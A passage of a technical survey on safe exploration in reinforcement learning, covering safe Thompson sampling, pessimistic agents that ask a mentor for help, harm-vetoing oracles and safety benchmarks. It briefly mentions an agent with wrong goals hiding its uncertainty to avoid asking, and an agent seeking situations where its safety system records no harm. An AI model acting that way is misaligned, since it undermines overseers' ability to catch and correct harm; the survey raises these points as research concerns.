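Chen and colleagues therefore sample only the reward and use a confidence bound for the risk. They choose the lower bound, so an arm counts as safe until the data show otherwise. If the risk limit is 20%, an arm with a high reward and a 30% risk then gets about 330 pulls in 10,000 rounds. In their setting, the agent can learn an arm's risk only by pulling that arm. They prove that any algorithm that reliably finds the best safe arm must, in long runs, pull such an arm about this often.

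Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019) use the upper bound instead in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, because in their setting actions do reveal something about one another. An action is a list of numbers $x$, such as doses of several drugs. Its expected reward is $x^\top\theta$ and its cost $x^\top\mu$, where $\theta$ and $\mu$ are unknown, and the cost may never exceed a limit $C$. After each action, the agent receives a noisy measurement of both. It draws one value of $\theta$ and takes the best action under it, subject to

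$$x^\top \hat\mu + \beta \lVert x \rVert_{V^{-1}} \le C.$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the estimate of $\mu$, and the second term is the margin of error for that action. An action meets this condition exactly when it satisfies the safety constraint for every plausible $\mu$.

Doing nothing ($x = 0$) causes no harm, so the agent always has a safe action. Scaling down a safe action also keeps it safe. The agent can therefore approach any safe action in small steps from zero, without the gap that stopped SafeOpt at setting 5. The ordinary test problem has no action between "stay" and "try", but if it did, the agent could begin with "try" at one-hundredth strength, which would lose 1 point if the action were harmful.

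Restricting the actions to a safe set interferes with the regret proof. Posterior sampling needs optimistic draws reasonably often, but early on the safe set may exclude the best action, and the rewards drawn for the actions inside it are too low. Moradipari and colleagues compensate by drawing the reward parameter $\theta$ from a wider distribution. If actions have size at most $\ell$, the unknowns have size at most $s$, and the safety limit is $C$, they widen it by a factor of $1 + 2\ell s/C$. With $\ell = s = 1$, this factor is 3 when $C = 1$ and 21 when $C = 0.1$. Widening makes ordinary posterior sampling more dangerous, but here it affects only the reward, so it can't admit an action that fails the safety check.

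The regret bound has the same order as for linear posterior sampling without constraints, about $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ for $d$ unknowns. The earlier Safe-LUCB, an optimistic algorithm with the same kind of safety check, has a bound that becomes worse when the best action lies on the safety limit. Moradipari and colleagues report that their algorithm has better worst-case regret, fewer settings to tune and better results in simulations. They credit its randomness with enlarging the safe set faster, presumably because varied actions provide measurements in more directions.

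Demirel, Ozdemir and Tekin (2021) apply the same division in *Safe Linear Leveling Bandits* to tasks such as insulin dosing, where a result can be too high or too low. The agent considers only doses that keep the result within both limits for every plausible value of the unknowns, plus a few known beforehand to be safe. It then draws one value of the unknowns at random and picks the dose that should come closest to the target under that value.

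### One draw or many

Finding the most harmful plausible model is usually intractable when states and actions are continuous. Vignola and colleagues approximate it by sampling. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws $M$ models $f^1, \dots, f^M$ from the prior and allows a policy only if

$$J_c(\pi, f^m) \le d - \Delta_\zeta \quad \text{for every } m = 1, \dots, M.$$

As data come in, it adjusts each sampled model to stay within the current confidence bounds.

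In the test problem, requiring the action to be harmless in each of five posterior draws, instead of in a single draw, lowers the probability of trying it from 5% to about 3 in 10 million. This is the reverse of optimistic posterior sampling, in which the agent acts on the best of its draws.

Rarer dangers require more draws. If "harmful" has a probability of 1%, 100 draws miss it 37% of the time, and the agent needs 299 to reduce that to 5%. But if it makes 299 fresh draws every round, it has a 99% chance of missing the danger at least once in 100 rounds. SBSRL avoids this by keeping the same sampled models throughout. Vignola and colleagues also describe a version that draws new models and needs more draws over time. For a danger with a 1% probability, the number of draws would rise from about 350 in the first episode to about 1,260 in the hundredth.

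With continuous dynamics, no sampled model will be exactly right, so the proof requires only that one of them be within $\zeta$ of the truth everywhere. If each draw has a probability $q$ of being that close, the agent needs

$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-q)}$$

draws for a failure probability of $\delta$. The tightening $\Delta_\zeta$ covers the remaining error:

$$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta\sqrt{n}\,\frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma},$$

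for $n$ state variables, episodes of $T$ steps, a maximum cost of $C_{\max}$ per step and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$.

By the safety theorem, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, every policy that passes the check has an expected cost of at most $d$ under the true dynamics. This covers all episodes and the final policy. The theorem assumes that the noise is normally distributed, that the true dynamics differ from a known starting model by no more than a known bound, and that at least one policy is safe by some margin under every model within that bound. It holds for any fixed true dynamics within the bound, whereas standard scenario methods, which also check a policy against sampled models, assume that the true dynamics come from the sampling distribution.

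With four state variables, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, the theorem requires a sampled model accurate to 0.000005 to keep the tightening below 1. The probability $q$ also shrinks exponentially with the number of state variables. If a draw has a 10% chance of being close enough in one variable, it has a one in 10 billion chance of being close enough in ten variables at once, and the agent needs about 30 billion draws. Vignola and colleagues say that far fewer draws are enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover those smaller numbers.

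SBSRL estimates reward with its average model and explores through an additional constraint, which requires the agent to choose a policy that passes through enough uncertain situations. The agent stops learning when no safe policy meets this requirement. If the most rewarding safe policy is already informative enough, the constraint changes nothing. As with SafeOpt, the final policy is close to the best only among those the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. The method assumes that the world resets after each episode, so damage that outlasts the reset counts only if the designer includes it in the cost.

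### Learning whether the risky action is safe

Adding a safety constraint to optimism about reward is not enough to solve the test problem with inspection. The constraint rules out trying, which leaves staying for 0 or inspecting for −1. An agent that picks the most rewarding permitted action stays in every round, because it ignores the only benefit of inspecting, which is that it might make trying permissible later. As and colleagues note more generally that optimism and posterior sampling both seek reward and do nothing to enlarge the safe set.

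Seeking information about reward can fail in the same way. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the highest reward within the safe set is near its left edge, but a better safe action lies beyond its right edge. An agent that seeks information only about the highest reward within the set keeps testing on the left. It doesn't test the right edge, because rewards there are low, so it never discovers that it could safely go further.

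The remedy is to value information about safety itself. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022), the agent chooses the safe action $x$ that solves

$$\max_{x \in S}\; \max_{z}\; I\left(y_x;\, \mathbf{1}[z \text{ is safe}]\right),$$

where $S$ is the safe set, $y_x$ is the result of $x$, and $I$ is the amount of information that this result gives about whether some other action $z$ is safe. The 2024 version also measures how much each test would reveal about the highest safe reward, and picks the test with the larger of the two values. With high probability it eventually finds the whole reachable safe set and the best action in it. Unlike SafeOpt, it doesn't need the constant $L$, but it depends more heavily on the Gaussian process being a good model.

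Unlike BayesExp and Inq, this agent explores only with actions that it already considers safe.

In the test problem, the agent can learn whether trying is safe only by inspecting, so it inspects in the first round. If the result is good, the agent removes "harmful" from the plausible set and is then allowed to try. Over 10,000 rounds, its expected total is about 499 points in both versions, the same as for the Bayes-optimal agent, and it never causes harm. It would also inspect with only ten rounds left, for an expected loss of 0.55 points, because it doesn't consider whether enough rounds remain to make the information worthwhile.

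An unreliable inspection takes longer. If each result is right 90% of the time, every good result multiplies the odds that the action is harmless by nine. The agent needs four more good results than bad ones before the probability that the action is harmful falls below 1%. If the action is harmful, the chance that good results ever outnumber bad ones by four is at most about 1 in 6,600.

If inspecting could do harm under some plausible hypothesis, the constraint rules it out too. The agent then stays in every round, as a pessimist would.

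## Pessimism with a mentor: asking before acting on the unknown

An agent in that position needs information from a source other than its own actions. One such source is a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can act in the agent's place for a round. Suppose the mentor in the test problem knows whether trying is harmless and acts accordingly, and the agent lets the mentor take the first round. If the mentor tries, the agent sees a reward of 1 and tries from then on. If the mentor stays, the agent stays too. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent's expected total is 500 points in both versions, minus the penalty for asking, and no harm occurs.

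Real mentors know less than this and have limited time, so the agent needs rules for when to ask and what to do when it doesn't.

### A pessimist that can ask

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use pessimism to choose actions and posterior sampling to decide when to ask. Their agent's hypotheses can depend on the whole history, so the theory does not assume that states repeat or that the agent can recover from mistakes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value $V_\nu^\pi$ of a policy $\pi$ under a hypothesis $\nu$ is a discounted average of future rewards. In each round, the agent does the following:

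1. It ranks its hypotheses by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a share $\beta$ of the posterior. We can call this set $\mathcal{M}^\beta$.
2. It finds the policy with the highest value under the worst hypothesis in the set, $\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$.
3. It draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor's policy, and works out how well that mentor would do in that world.
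4. It asks if the mentor's value is higher than its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

An unlucky draw here can only make the agent ask the mentor unnecessarily or fail to ask when it should, whereas in ordinary posterior sampling it can lead to a catastrophic action.

The share $\beta$ replaces the minimum probability from the earlier sections. If the agent has 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, a 1% threshold rules out all of them, while a $\beta$ of 95% keeps 951. But the agent still drops the least probable hypotheses first, so it keeps a "harmful" hypothesis with 0.5% probability only if $\beta$ is at least 99.5%.

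In the test problem, this agent asks surprisingly rarely. If we rescale the rewards so that −100 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1, staying is worth about 0.990. A mentor who always tries would gain only 0.0099 more, and only under "harmless", which the agent draws 5% of the time. With the margin Cohen and Hutter suggest as an example, spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent asks at most about once in 4,000 rounds. If a harmful try loses a million points, it asks at most about once in 40 million rounds, because the possible gain is a much smaller fraction of the range of rewards. A margin that is usually much smaller would lead to more questions, and the proofs would still hold.

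### Events that have never happened

The main safety theorem covers any event that has not yet happened, such as a particular kind of accident. If $\beta$ is high enough, with high probability the agent never causes that event for the first time, however long it runs. The designer doesn't have to describe the event or be able to recognise it. The theorem only requires the event to be simple enough to compute, so that the agent's hypotheses can include it.

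The proof uses a hypothesis $\mu_E$ that matches the true world until the event $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards:

1. Until $E$ happens, $\mu_E$ predicts the data exactly as well as the truth does, so the ratio of their posteriors never changes.
2. The posterior of the truth is unlikely to fall far below its prior. The chance that it ever falls to a tenth of its prior, for example, is at most 10%.
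3. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ therefore probably stays in the set for good.
4. A policy that is about to cause $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent picks another policy if one has a positive worst-case value, and otherwise asks the mentor.

The "Try Everything" theorem relies on a hypothesis similar to $\mu_E$, but with heaven in place of zero reward. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to test that hypothesis, while a pessimist avoids testing $\mu_E$.

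If $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior probability of $\mu_E$, the chance that the agent causes $E$ is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

With a prior of one in a million, keeping this below 1% requires a $\beta$ of 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone for a while first, which would raise the probability of the truth before the agent takes over. If that raised the probability of $\mu_E$ to 1%, a $\beta$ of 99.99% would be enough.

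The required $\beta$ differs from event to event, so no single setting below 1 covers every possible accident. The theorem also applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to do something useful either.

### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, despite this caution, the agent's policy is in the long run worth at least as much as the mentor's, and its probability of asking goes to zero. As data accumulate, the hypotheses in the set increasingly agree about the results of the agent's own policy. They also increasingly agree about the results of the mentor's policy, as long as the agent keeps asking. The worst-case estimates of those policies' values then approach the true values. If the mentor's policy were still clearly better, the agent would keep asking until it had learned enough to do as well.

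The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, "heads" gives a reward of 1 and "tails" gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. The mentor averages 0.75. In the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of $\beta$, so it averages more. This improvement doesn't require anything new to happen, because the mentor has already taken both actions.

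Neither result bounds how long the agent takes. The agent could ask the mentor in each of the first million rounds without contradicting the theorem. The true world must also be among the agent's hypotheses, and if the hypothesis class is broad enough to make that likely, the posterior is intractable to compute. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

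The safety theorem does not cover the mentor's own behaviour. If the mentor causes an accident, that accident has a precedent, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't repeat it.

### Asking in order to learn

Mentee, an earlier design by Cohen and colleagues, asks when it expects to learn something. It uses nearly the same measure of information as Inq, but it explores only by letting the mentor act. Its probability of asking is

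$$\sum_{m=1}^{\infty} \frac{p_m}{m(m+1)},$$

where $p_m$ is the average of $\min(1, \eta G_{m,k}/m)$ over the values of $k$ from 0 to $m-1$, and $G_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ rounds ago, to get from $m$ rounds of watching the mentor. This covers both how the world works and what the mentor tends to do. The constant $\eta$ sets how readily Mentee asks, and the weights add up to 1, so the result is always a valid probability. As with Inq, the probability goes to zero, and Mentee's policy also ends up at least as good as the mentor's.

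When Mentee isn't asking the mentor, it maximises expected reward under its whole posterior, without pessimism. Cohen and colleagues therefore claim only that its exploration is safe, and note that it could still destroy itself by relying on a wrong prediction. In the recoverable test problem, Mentee would try the action itself if its discounting made the run longer than about 1,900 rounds. If it already knew the mentor's habits and used the $\eta$ from the experiment below, it would have less than a 2% chance of asking first.

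The experiment compares Mentee with posterior sampling, BayesExp and Inq on a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell has a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that enters a trap receives −30 in every later round. Reward dispensers are at least five moves from the start and give a reward of 1 with 75% probability. An agent that steps onto five unexamined cells has a 67% chance of hitting a trap. The mentor knows where the traps are and avoids them, but otherwise moves at random.

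Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the three other agents and more than its mentor. It asked its mentor in 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points), while the other agents explored until they fell into traps. Cohen and colleagues report one random seed and say that other seeds gave similar results.

This shows that a mentor who doesn't know where the rewards are can still be very useful. It is weaker evidence for Mentee's rule for asking, since the other agents had no mentor. A version of posterior sampling that asked before entering unexamined cells might have done as well. The mentor's perfect knowledge of the traps also removed the hardest part of the problem.

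### Counting damage from the start

The guarantees for Mentee and for Cohen and Hutter's agent compare the agent with the mentor starting from the agent's current state. Like asymptotic optimality, they therefore do not count the loss from falling into a trap. In their work on irreversible MDPs, Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same state, let each follow its own path, and compare their total rewards. If the mentor reaches a state that gives a reward of 1 every round forever and the agent reaches one that gives 0 forever, the agent's regret grows with every round.

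Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019) had already achieved a guarantee of this kind for worlds with finitely many states. The agent can delegate any decision to an adviser. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the agent takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the adviser take it there. The adviser must never take an unsafe action and must have some chance of taking the best one. Even if the adviser usually chooses badly, the agent's average regret, meaning its shortfall from the best possible reward, then goes to zero as it discounts the future less and less.

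The method needs a finite list of hypotheses, and its regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. If the adviser takes the best action 1% of the time, the agent has to delegate about 100 times in a state before it sees that action. With 1,000 states, that is about 100,000 delegated decisions.

If the same situation never recurs exactly, the agent must generalise. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume that advice remains nearly valid in similar situations. Under this assumption, if an agent in situation $s$ follows the mentor's advice for situation $s'$ instead of the advice for $s$, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two situations.

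They measure success by the probability of getting through the whole run, which is the product of the probabilities for each round. This is much stricter than average regret because even a small risk per round adds up over a long run.

Even with this assumption, asking in a shrinking share of rounds isn't enough in general. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, and the safe action varies without any pattern across sections. If the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds, at least 9,000 sections remain unexamined. It guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds, so its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would certainly survive.

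The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if there were no catastrophes. The algorithm predicts what the mentor would do and occasionally asks for advice at random, which improves its predictions. It also asks whenever the mentor has not already advised the predicted action in a sufficiently similar situation. Learning keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the risk each mistake adds.

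Plaut and colleagues later gave a more general proof that this works. With $n$ numbers to describe a situation, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about $T^{1/(2n+2)}$ mistakes in $T$ rounds, each adding a risk of at most $T^{-1/(n+1)}$. The total added risk is

$$T^{1/(2n+2)} \times T^{-1/(n+1)} = T^{-1/(2n+2)}.$$

For a million rounds and $n=1$, this means about 32 mistakes, each adding at most 0.1% to the risk, for a total of at most about 3%. Longer runs have a lower total risk because the designer sets a stricter similarity check for them.

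The same algorithm works for MDPs with traps and infinitely many states. In an MDP, one wrong step can lose up to 1 point in every later round, so a total risk of 3% means a regret of at most about 3% of $T$. Regret and the number of questions are then both of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, which is sublinear. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for infinite MDPs with irreversible mistakes.

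### Vetoing actions

A mentor acts in the agent's place, but a safety system could instead judge the actions that the agent proposes. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the problem to a committee whose members have different theories, all compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Taking the highest estimate of harm from any member would be safe, but a very implausible theory could then block everything. They therefore weight each theory by its posterior and pick the theory $\tilde\tau$ that maximises

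$$P(\tau \mid D) \times P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau, D),$$

where $D$ is the data and $x$ is the proposed action in its context. The system vetoes the action if the chance of harm under $\tilde\tau$ is above a limit.

Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| B | 9% | 50% | 4.5% |
| C | 1% | 100% | 1.0% |

Theory B has the highest product, so the system puts the chance of harm at 50%. The posterior average is 7.3% and the worst case is 100%. With a limit of 10%, a system that used the average would allow the action, but this one vetoes it.

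If the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the true theory has a positive prior, the true theory eventually has the highest posterior. From then on, the estimate is never below the true chance of harm. The chosen theory's posterior is no higher than the true theory's, but its posterior times its predicted chance of harm is at least as high, so it must predict at least as much harm.

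Before then, the estimate can be too low. If C is the true theory in the example, harm is certain but the estimate is 50%. The agent also doesn't know when it has enough data. Its data are rarely independent, because they depend on its own earlier actions. For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues prove bounds that hold only with some probability, and making a bound more reliable generally makes it looser.

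In the test problem, the system vetoes trying because "harmful" has by far the highest product. But a veto provides no new information, so without another source of data the agent stays stuck, like an ordinary pessimist. Bengio and colleagues leave collecting data about harm to future work. They also note that an agent might look for unusual situations in which harm occurs but the system records none.

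### What asking costs

If agents needed help in 6.7% of steps, as Mentee did, one mentor could look after about 15 of them, provided their requests never coincided. The theoretical guarantees can require far more help. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound of Plaut and colleagues allows about 32,000 questions in a million rounds for $n = 1$, 178,000 for $n = 3$ and 534,000 for $n = 10$. They acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when $n$ is large, and suggest that data collected beforehand could reduce the need for questions.

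Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that nobody should use agents for high-stakes work without at least partial supervision, but accepts that commercial pressure may lead companies to do so anyway. People also answer slowly, so the agent needs something safe to do while it waits.

Knowing when to ask is difficult too. The guarantee for irreversible MDPs requires the agent to measure the similarity of situations perfectly. In a 2022 experiment that Plaut describes, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game, on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the wall. Plaut's group later let an agent in this game hand control to an expert for the rest of the level. Several sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random at the start of a level.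 One of the two best methods gave the agent a fixed chance of asking at every step, so the longer it went without finding the coin, the more likely it was to have asked. This works only because running to the wrong place in CoinRun does no harm before the agent asks.

A fallible mentor limits all of these methods. If the mentor has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, it has only a 37% chance of avoiding one for 10,000 rounds, and an agent that matches the mentor does no better. Cohen and Hutter still see an advantage in having the mentor act instead of watch for danger. A person may fail to recognise a complicated sequence of actions as dangerous, yet be very unlikely to carry it out.

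The agent could also have reasons not to ask. Plaut concedes that an agent with the wrong goals would probably hide its uncertainty, and intends the approach as part of training rather than as a way to catch such agents later.

When a mentor is available, an agent that is too pessimistic keeps asking for help instead of acting. Cohen and Hutter's agent asks in every round in which its set of hypotheses contains, for each action, one under which that action leads to zero reward forever. They prove that there are only finitely many such rounds, assuming that the rewards the agent actually receives stay above some positive minimum, but they give no limit on the number.

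### Learning without a mentor

Without a mentor, the agent might first practise in a setting where it can observe catastrophes without causing them. In the test problem, one practice try would reveal the truth. But if an action causes a disaster only once in 1,000 tries, the agent needs about 3,000 practice tries for a 95% chance of seeing one. The practice setting must also resemble the real one. Cohen and colleagues compare such practice to childhood, when parents try to arrange things so that a child may break an arm but not a neck. Plaut and colleagues doubt that practice alone is enough, because a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations that its training did not include.

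Liaw and Plaut let the agent abstain in such situations. They assume that committing to an action has a positive reward in a fully familiar situation, and that this reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from that situation. In a run of $T$ rounds, the agent always abstains when that distance exceeds about $\ln T$. Within that distance, it divides the situations into small cells and commits in each cell until the data show that the average reward there is negative. The agent is therefore optimistic where the possible loss is limited and pessimistic everywhere else. With $L=1$ and 10,000 rounds, the agent loses at most about 9 points from a single mistake.

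Regret is sublinear if situations come from a fixed distribution. By contrast, a rule that commits in the first round without checking how unfamiliar the situation is can have infinite expected regret if extreme situations are common enough.

Caution fails if every situation is very unfamiliar, say at a distance of $T$. Committing even once could lose about $LT$ points, while always abstaining could forgo $T$ points, and the agent has no safer situation in which to learn whether committing would help or hurt. No algorithm can then guarantee sublinear regret, and Liaw and Plaut recommend abstaining in every round.

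## Experiments: how often the rules cause harm

Over 100 rounds of the test problem, an optimistic agent has a 95% chance of a harmful try, a posterior-sampling agent 94%, an IDS agent about 5% and a pessimist zero. Results from simulated and real machines are harder to interpret because the hazards are milder, the agents rely on approximate models, and some experiments mainly measure how the finished policy behaves rather than what happened during learning.

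### What the benchmarks count as harm

Safety Gym and its successor Safety-Gymnasium are the standard benchmarks for learning under a safety constraint. A simulated robot has to reach a goal or press a button while avoiding obstacles. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses two of these tasks. The robot incurs a cost of 1 whenever it hits an obstacle, enters a forbidden zone or presses the wrong button. The limit is a total cost of 10 per episode, and an episode lasts up to 400 steps. The robot carries on after a collision and the next episode starts afresh, so nothing it does is irreversible.

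A limit of this kind allows a lot of harm. Training lasts 5 million steps, or at least 12,500 episodes. An agent that made all 10 of its allowed unsafe moves in each of 12,500 episodes would make 125,000 unsafe moves without exceeding the limit.

The Real-World RL suite adds safety limits to standard control tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a moving cart. In a similar task, Vignola and colleagues limit how far the cart may move from the centre. They also test a real remote-controlled race car, with a limit of 15 on the kinetic energy it loses in collisions with tyres, which allows light contact. These tasks restart after every episode too, and Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that restarting a real machine by hand is often difficult. The grid of traps on which Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee is a rare example of a task without restarts.

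Experiments also differ in whether they count harm during training or only harm caused by the final policy. An agent that crashes 1,000 times in training and never again gets a perfect score if only the final policy counts. Most theorems about safe exploration concern harm during training, but a company that trains in a simulator may care only about the final policy.

### Optimism against posterior sampling in small problems

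*An Empirical Evaluation of Posterior Sampling for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Gajane and colleagues, 2022) compares two posterior-sampling algorithms with three optimistic ones in three environments. The environments include small grids in which the fast route to the goal passes through risky states. One optimistic algorithm overestimates reward and underestimates cost, another overestimates both, and the third assumes the most favourable plausible transition probabilities. Posterior sampling was at least as good as the best existing methods in all three environments, and significantly better in some.

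Provodin and colleagues measure harm by adding up the excess over the limit at every step, without letting safe steps offset unsafe ones. This avoids the cancellation that gives some algorithms a total violation of zero, but it also penalises acceptable behaviour, such as that of the best policy in their grids, which sometimes takes the fast route. Suppose a risky step counts as 1 and the limit is an average of 0.2 per step. An agent that takes a risky step a fifth of the time meets the limit exactly, yet its measured excess reaches 1,600 after 10,000 steps.

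The assumptions also rule out avoidable traps. Under any fixed policy, the agent must eventually settle into the same set of recurring states, wherever it starts. If there were an avoidable trap, an agent that started inside it would settle into different states from one that stayed out of it.

In a follow-up, *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Provodin, Gajane and colleagues (2023) introduced PSCONRL, a posterior-sampling algorithm that outperformed existing algorithms on three benchmarks. But if no policy meets the safety limit under the model it has drawn, PSCONRL acts uniformly at random until the next draw. If one of four actions were harmful, it would then choose that action about a quarter of the time.

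The theory guarantees that sampled models will allow an acceptable policy, but the guarantee applies only after the agent has taken every action in every state at least $\sqrt{T}$ times. In a run of a million steps, that means at least 1,000 times each, including the harmful actions. The regret bound still holds because costs lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can always get from any state to any other.

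Aggarwal and colleagues compared posterior sampling with optimism on a queue with room for five customers. The agent controls how fast it serves customers and how many it admits, with a constraint on each. Over 50 runs of 500,000 steps, posterior sampling soon came close to the best average reward possible within the constraints, 4.48 per step. The optimistic algorithm did poorly at first, which they attribute to its wide confidence bounds. A different optimistic algorithm, which bounds each transition probability separately, did badly throughout, although it updated its policy most often. This fits the earlier analysis of how separate bounds compound.

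Posterior sampling did not breach the constraints, but its rewards and costs varied more than the optimistic algorithm's because its draws add randomness. This variation matters for safety, as does the average. If costs follow a bell curve whose average is one standard deviation below the limit, 16% of runs exceed the limit. If the spread doubles and the average stays the same, 31% do. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore recommend the optimistic algorithm where performance has to stay within tight bounds, and posterior sampling where some variation is tolerable.

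Policies can do little serious harm in the queue. One that ignores both constraints earns 4.80 per step and exceeds them by 2 and 0.88 points, the most the available actions allow. In the test problem, by contrast, a harmful try loses 100 times what a harmless one gains.

### When optimism beat posterior sampling

An older experiment with neural networks had the opposite result. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, trained five networks to predict the next state and used them in three ways:

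- A greedy agent maximised its average reward over the networks' predictions.
- An approximate version of Thompson sampling picked one network at random for each episode and planned with it.
- Their optimistic algorithm, H-UCRL, treated the disagreement between the networks as a margin of error and planned as if it could choose the most favourable next state within that margin at every step.

In the main test, a pendulum hangs at rest and the agent earns reward only for swinging it upright. Effort is penalised, so doing nothing scores zero and an attempt that falls short scores below zero. Without the penalty, all three agents (greedy, Thompson sampling and H-UCRL) learned to swing the pendulum up. With a penalty of 0.1, the greedy agent succeeded only sometimes, and with 0.2, only H-UCRL succeeded. On a cart-pole task with a penalty of 0.2, H-UCRL had found the manoeuvre after five episodes,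 while Thompson sampling found it in only one run, after the 35th episode. On two robot-arm tasks with rewards that guided the agent towards the goal, the three agents performed equally well.

Curi and colleagues were surprised that Thompson sampling failed and investigated why. The networks' predictions still differed, so the failure was not simply due to the networks agreeing. Adding more networks hardly helped. With a penalty of 0.1, ensembles of 20, 50 and 100 networks each found the manoeuvre in one run out of five, and with a penalty of 0.2 none did. Two other ways of approximating the posterior also failed.

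In the most informative check, Curi and colleagues took the five networks saved after the first episode of H-UCRL's training and looked for the best policy under each one separately. None of the networks predicted a successful swing-up. H-UCRL found a predicted swing-up by combining favourable predictions from different networks at different steps. Curi and colleagues concluded that five networks can represent the uncertainty about a single step but not the variety of possible sequences. They reasoned that if five networks are enough for one step, ten steps need $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million.

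H-UCRL therefore succeeded by acting on a sequence of events that was impossible under every individual network's predictions. The same compounding of optimistic assumptions led an agent down the low road, which had a $10^{-23}$ chance of being better. It helped here because the pendulum could swing up and a failed attempt wasted only effort. The same behavior would have been dangerous if the attempt had risked a permanent loss.

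The penalty for effort was also known, so the experiment tested whether agents persist despite a small, certain loss, not whether they avoid uncertain harm. Thompson sampling failed by leaving the pendulum hanging, which would have been the right choice in the trap version of the test problem. The experiment also used a crude approximation of the posterior. Provodin et al. and Aggarwal et al. found that posterior sampling did well in small problems with a finite number of states, where an agent can sample transition probabilities from an exact posterior.

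### Being optimistic about cost during training

A limit on average cost can permit rare disasters, so some algorithms instead limit the average cost of the worst episodes, for example the worst 5%. McCarthy and colleagues found that one such risk-averse algorithm, WCSAC, could become too cautious to learn. Their alternative, ORAC, has the same goal for the final policy but explores less cautiously during training, favouring actions that could plausibly have high reward and low cost.

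They tested both in a maze with two routes. The long one always has a cost of 4. The short one has a cost of 2 if a guard is absent and 20 if the guard is present, and the agent can't see which. The limit is 5. If the guard is present 15% of the time, the average cost of the short route is

$$0.85 \times 2 + 0.15 \times 20 = 4.7,$$

which is within the limit, even though the cost in about one episode in seven is four times the limit. A risk-neutral algorithm, SAC-Lagrangian, chose this route in all ten runs. A limit on the worst 5% of episodes rules it out, because the guard is present in all of them.

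WCSAC learned to take the long route in 60% of runs and ORAC in all of them. When the guard was present only 10% of the time, WCSAC learned to do so in 30% of runs and ORAC in 80%. McCarthy and colleagues describe failed runs in which the risk-averse agent took neither route, so it caused no harm but was useless, much like the pessimist that never inspects. They attribute the failures to overestimates of the long route's cost, which the agent could have corrected by trying it.

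The results on Safety-Gymnasium were less clear-cut. The table gives averages over ten training runs, each tested on 100 episodes. The risk-averse algorithms had to keep the average cost of the worst half of episodes below 10.

| Task and algorithm | Reward | Average cost | Average cost, worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal: risk-neutral | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 |
| Reach a goal: WCSAC | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 |
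| Reach a goal: ORAC | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| Press a button: risk-neutral | 14.6 | 19.7 | 29.4 |
| Press a button: WCSAC | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| Press a button: ORAC | 13.9 | 5.4 | 9.6 |

The risk-neutral algorithm's average cost exceeded the limit. The two risk-averse algorithms had about a third of its average cost and less than 5% lower reward. The differences between WCSAC and ORAC are all smaller than the standard deviation across runs, so this table is weak evidence for optimism. Early in training on the goal task, ORAC had lower costs and higher rewards than WCSAC, so bolder exploration doesn't necessarily cause more harm. But McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC does not guarantee safety during training.

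Caution reduced reward much more in a third setting, CityLearn, where the agent manages a building's heating, cooling and battery and can't prevent power cuts. The safety constraint limits how far the temperature strays over a month to 720. The risk-neutral algorithm had an average deviation of 773 and a reward of −606. ORAC reduced the deviation to 630, but its reward fell to −1,299, and WCSAC had a deviation of 623 and a reward of −1,418. A risk-averse agent has to keep energy in reserve for power cuts, which accounts for some of the lost reward.

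### Pessimism about harm

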